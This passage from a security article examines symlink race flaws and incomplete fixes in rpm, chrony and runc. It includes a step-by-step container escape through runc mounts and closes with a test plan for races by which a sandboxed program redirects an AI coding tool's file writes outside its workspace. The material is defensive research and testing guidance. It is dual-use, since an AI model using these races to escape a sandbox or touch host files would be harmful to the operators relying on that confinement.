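A "vulnerable" verdict shows that the dangerous order of events is possible in that configuration, but not how often an attacker could achieve it. The hold gives the test unlimited time, which a real attacker doesn't have.

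Some races are hard or impossible to hold open. Chronos normally stops a call before the kernel looks up any part of the path, so it can't test an exchange halfway through a single lookup without stopping the kernel itself. In other cases, the program and the attacker's change need the same lock, so stopping one also stops the other. For two of the 23 flaws that Naeem and Henry studied, both in the Linux kernel, Chronos could confirm the vulnerable version but not the repair.

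Seccomp exists only on Linux. Developers on other systems can use the same approach if they can stop their own program with a debugger or add a pause to a test build. The test still has to confirm that the swap finished before the program continued.

### Repairs that missed a path

Naeem and Henry read each repair for places where the program still used a name, then attacked those places. All 22 repairs they tested against the original attack stopped it. Of the 14 they tested against variants aimed at other paths, 12 stopped them and two, in rpm and chrony, did not.

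In response to two flaws from 2017, the developers of the package manager rpm decided that it should follow a symlink to a directory only if root or the target directory's owner had made the link. msiddiqu (2021) reported in *CVE-2021-35937 rpm* that this check was itself open to a race, because rpm called lstat() on the link and then created the file with a separate open().

msiddiqu (2021), in *CVE-2021-35939 rpm*, reported another gap, which needed no race. rpm checked only the file's parent directory, so an attacker could put a link earlier in the path. On openSUSE, someone who controlled the account of the web-analytics program Matomo could plant such a link before an update. rpm would then replace a file belonging to the monitoring program Icinga and make the Matomo account its owner.

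A third flaw, CVE-2021-35938, affected the calls that set a file's owner and permissions after installation. According to the release notes for RPM 4.18.0, the developers changed file and directory operations to use descriptors "throughout". But when an upgrade left a file's contents unchanged, version 4.18.0 still set the file's mode by name, so Naeem and Henry could redirect the change. Version 4.18.1 set the mode through the descriptor and passed the held test.

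By then, the official records already listed the flaw as fixed. *CVE-2021-35938 rpm* (msiddiqu, 2021) gives 4.18.0 as the fixed version. In April 2026, Debian's *CVE-2021-35938* also listed Debian 12's rpm package, which is based on 4.18.0, as fixed. Naeem and Henry tested that package three times and redirected the mode change each time. Debian corrected its entry in November 2026 after they reported the problem.

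The August 2025 release notes for chrony 4.8 describe hiding the client program's socket to "mitigate" the race over its permissions. In held tests, Naeem and Henry still redirected the permissions change in all ten runs of version 4.8 and all ten of version 4.9.

The ordinary attack succeeded once in 1,200 attempts. At that rate, a developer would need about 3,600 failed attacks to be 95% confident that the race is closed, and a single success is too little data to estimate the rate well. The maintainers have proposed a repair that passed all ten held tests, but no release included it when Naeem and Henry wrote their paper. Confining chrony with seccomp rules or SELinux can block the attack in the meantime.

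A repair also has to reach the packages that people install. For 14 of the repairs, Naeem and Henry tested packages from several Linux distributions. Only seven of those repairs were present in every package they tested.

### How runc's repair brought back an older flaw

runc's developers repaired one flaw in 2019, and their repair of another in 2021 undid it. The original flaw, CVE-2019-19921, involved /proc, which runc mounts inside each container. An attacker could make /proc a symlink in the container's image, and runc would follow it and mount the real /proc somewhere the attacker controlled.

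In *rootfs*, Sarai (2019) added an lstat() check that blocked mounting /proc on anything except an ordinary directory. Sarai called this "just a hotfix" and warned that an attacker could bypass it if another container controlled the root directory. The complete solution would be to move runc to libpathrs.

In May 2021, Sarai (2021), in *CVE-2021-30465*, announced the mount race that Chronos later tested. Redirecting one mount wasn't enough to reach the host's files, because the mount appeared only in the new container's view of the file system. The attacker needed two mounts:

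1. The attacker redirected a mount so that their own directory covered the place where Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, keeps volumes.
2. In that directory, they had put a symlink to the host's root directory, with the same name as another volume.
3. runc then mounted that volume in the container by name. It followed the link and exposed the host's whole file system.

The fix in version 1.0.0-rc95 made runc mount through a descriptor for the directory it had checked. But the new code resolved the path before the 2019 check on /proc. If /proc was a symlink, runc now checked the target directory and accepted it, so the check no longer protected anything.

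Nobody reported the return of CVE-2019-19921 for almost two years. Beuc found it while preparing the 2019 fix for Debian's long-term support releases (*CVE-2019-19921 re-introduction/regression*). The original test attack worked again after a few tries, letting a container overwrite the host's core_pattern setting, which can name a program for the kernel to run when another program crashes.

Beuc recommended a new CVE number because many distributions had already marked the old flaw as fixed. The new number was CVE-2023-27561. According to runc's *v1.1.5*, CVE-2023-27561 was present from version 1.0.0-rc95 to 1.1.4, and the same patch fixed a variant, CVE-2023-28642.

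| runc version | CVE-2019-19921, the /proc symlink | CVE-2021-30465, the mount race |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.0.0-rc9 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| 1.0.0-rc10 to rc94 | Fixed | Vulnerable |
| 1.0.0-rc95 to 1.1.4 | Vulnerable again, as CVE-2023-27561 | Fixed |
| 1.1.5 and later | Fixed | Fixed |

These ranges apply to runc's own releases. Distributions often copy a security fix into an older version, and the flaw can come with it. Ubuntu 20.04's runc package included the 2021 fix, and Chronos found that package vulnerable to the /proc attack.

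Chronos labels the 2021 change as fixed for the mount race but vulnerable to the /proc symlink. A test kept from 2019 would have caught this mistake before release, so a project needs to keep running its tests for old flaws after it repairs new ones.

runc had a similar problem in 2026. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N6TD9MF6* describes how an unreleased Anthropic model found it by analysing the source code. runc created the container's devices through descriptors, but two neighbouring functions still created and removed links in /dev by name. If a malicious image contained a symlink at /dev, those functions followed it and changed a directory on the host.

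The attack required no race, and a held test of the older mount flaws would not have covered it. The attacker could only create links with fixed names and delete files called ptmx. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) rates the impact as low and says the flaw is exploitable under Podman and containerd but not Docker. Versions 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3 fix the flaw.

### A test list for file-writing tools

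For Claude Code's parent-directory race, Jha recommends tests that exchange an ancestor directory after the permission check. They should cover existing files, missing parent directories, Edit, Write and any internal function that shares their code. The same tests suit any file tool that works beside a less trusted program, with the following set-up:

1. Create a canary file outside the workspace, where the tool can write but the sandboxed program can't. Record its contents, inode, owner, mode and modification time.
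2. Pause the tool after its permission check and before each later call that uses a name. Run a separate test for each pause.
3. Make the exchange from inside the sandbox and confirm that it finished. If it didn't, count the test as indeterminate.
4. Let the tool continue, then check the canary and find out where the tool wrote the new contents.

| Test | What to change | What a safe tool does |
|---|---|---|
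| Existing target | Exchange the file's parent directory with a link to the canary's directory | Edits the original file or refuses |
| Missing parents | Request a file that needs several new directories, and make the exchange after the first one appears | Creates the rest in the original directory or refuses |
| Swapped ancestor | Repeat both tests for every directory that the sandboxed program can rename | Leaves the canary unchanged |
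| Swapped file | Replace the file itself with a link to the canary, including while an approval prompt is open | Edits the original file, replaces the link or refuses |
| Hard link | Before the test, give the canary a second name in the workspace and ask the tool to edit it | Replaces only the name in the workspace or refuses |
| Every write path | Repeat the relevant tests for creating, editing, renaming and deleting files, and for changing their owner or mode | Leaves the canary unchanged |
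| Control | Make the same requests without any exchange or link | Completes each request and leaves the canary unchanged |

The control matters because a tool that refused every request would pass all the other tests. The developer should also run the tests on a version with a known race. If the matching test passes there, it isn't exercising the race, so its result on the repaired version can't be trusted. Other protections, such as SELinux or a kernel link setting, can also hide a flaw. If one of them blocks the redirected write, the canary stays unchanged even though the tool's code is still unsafe.
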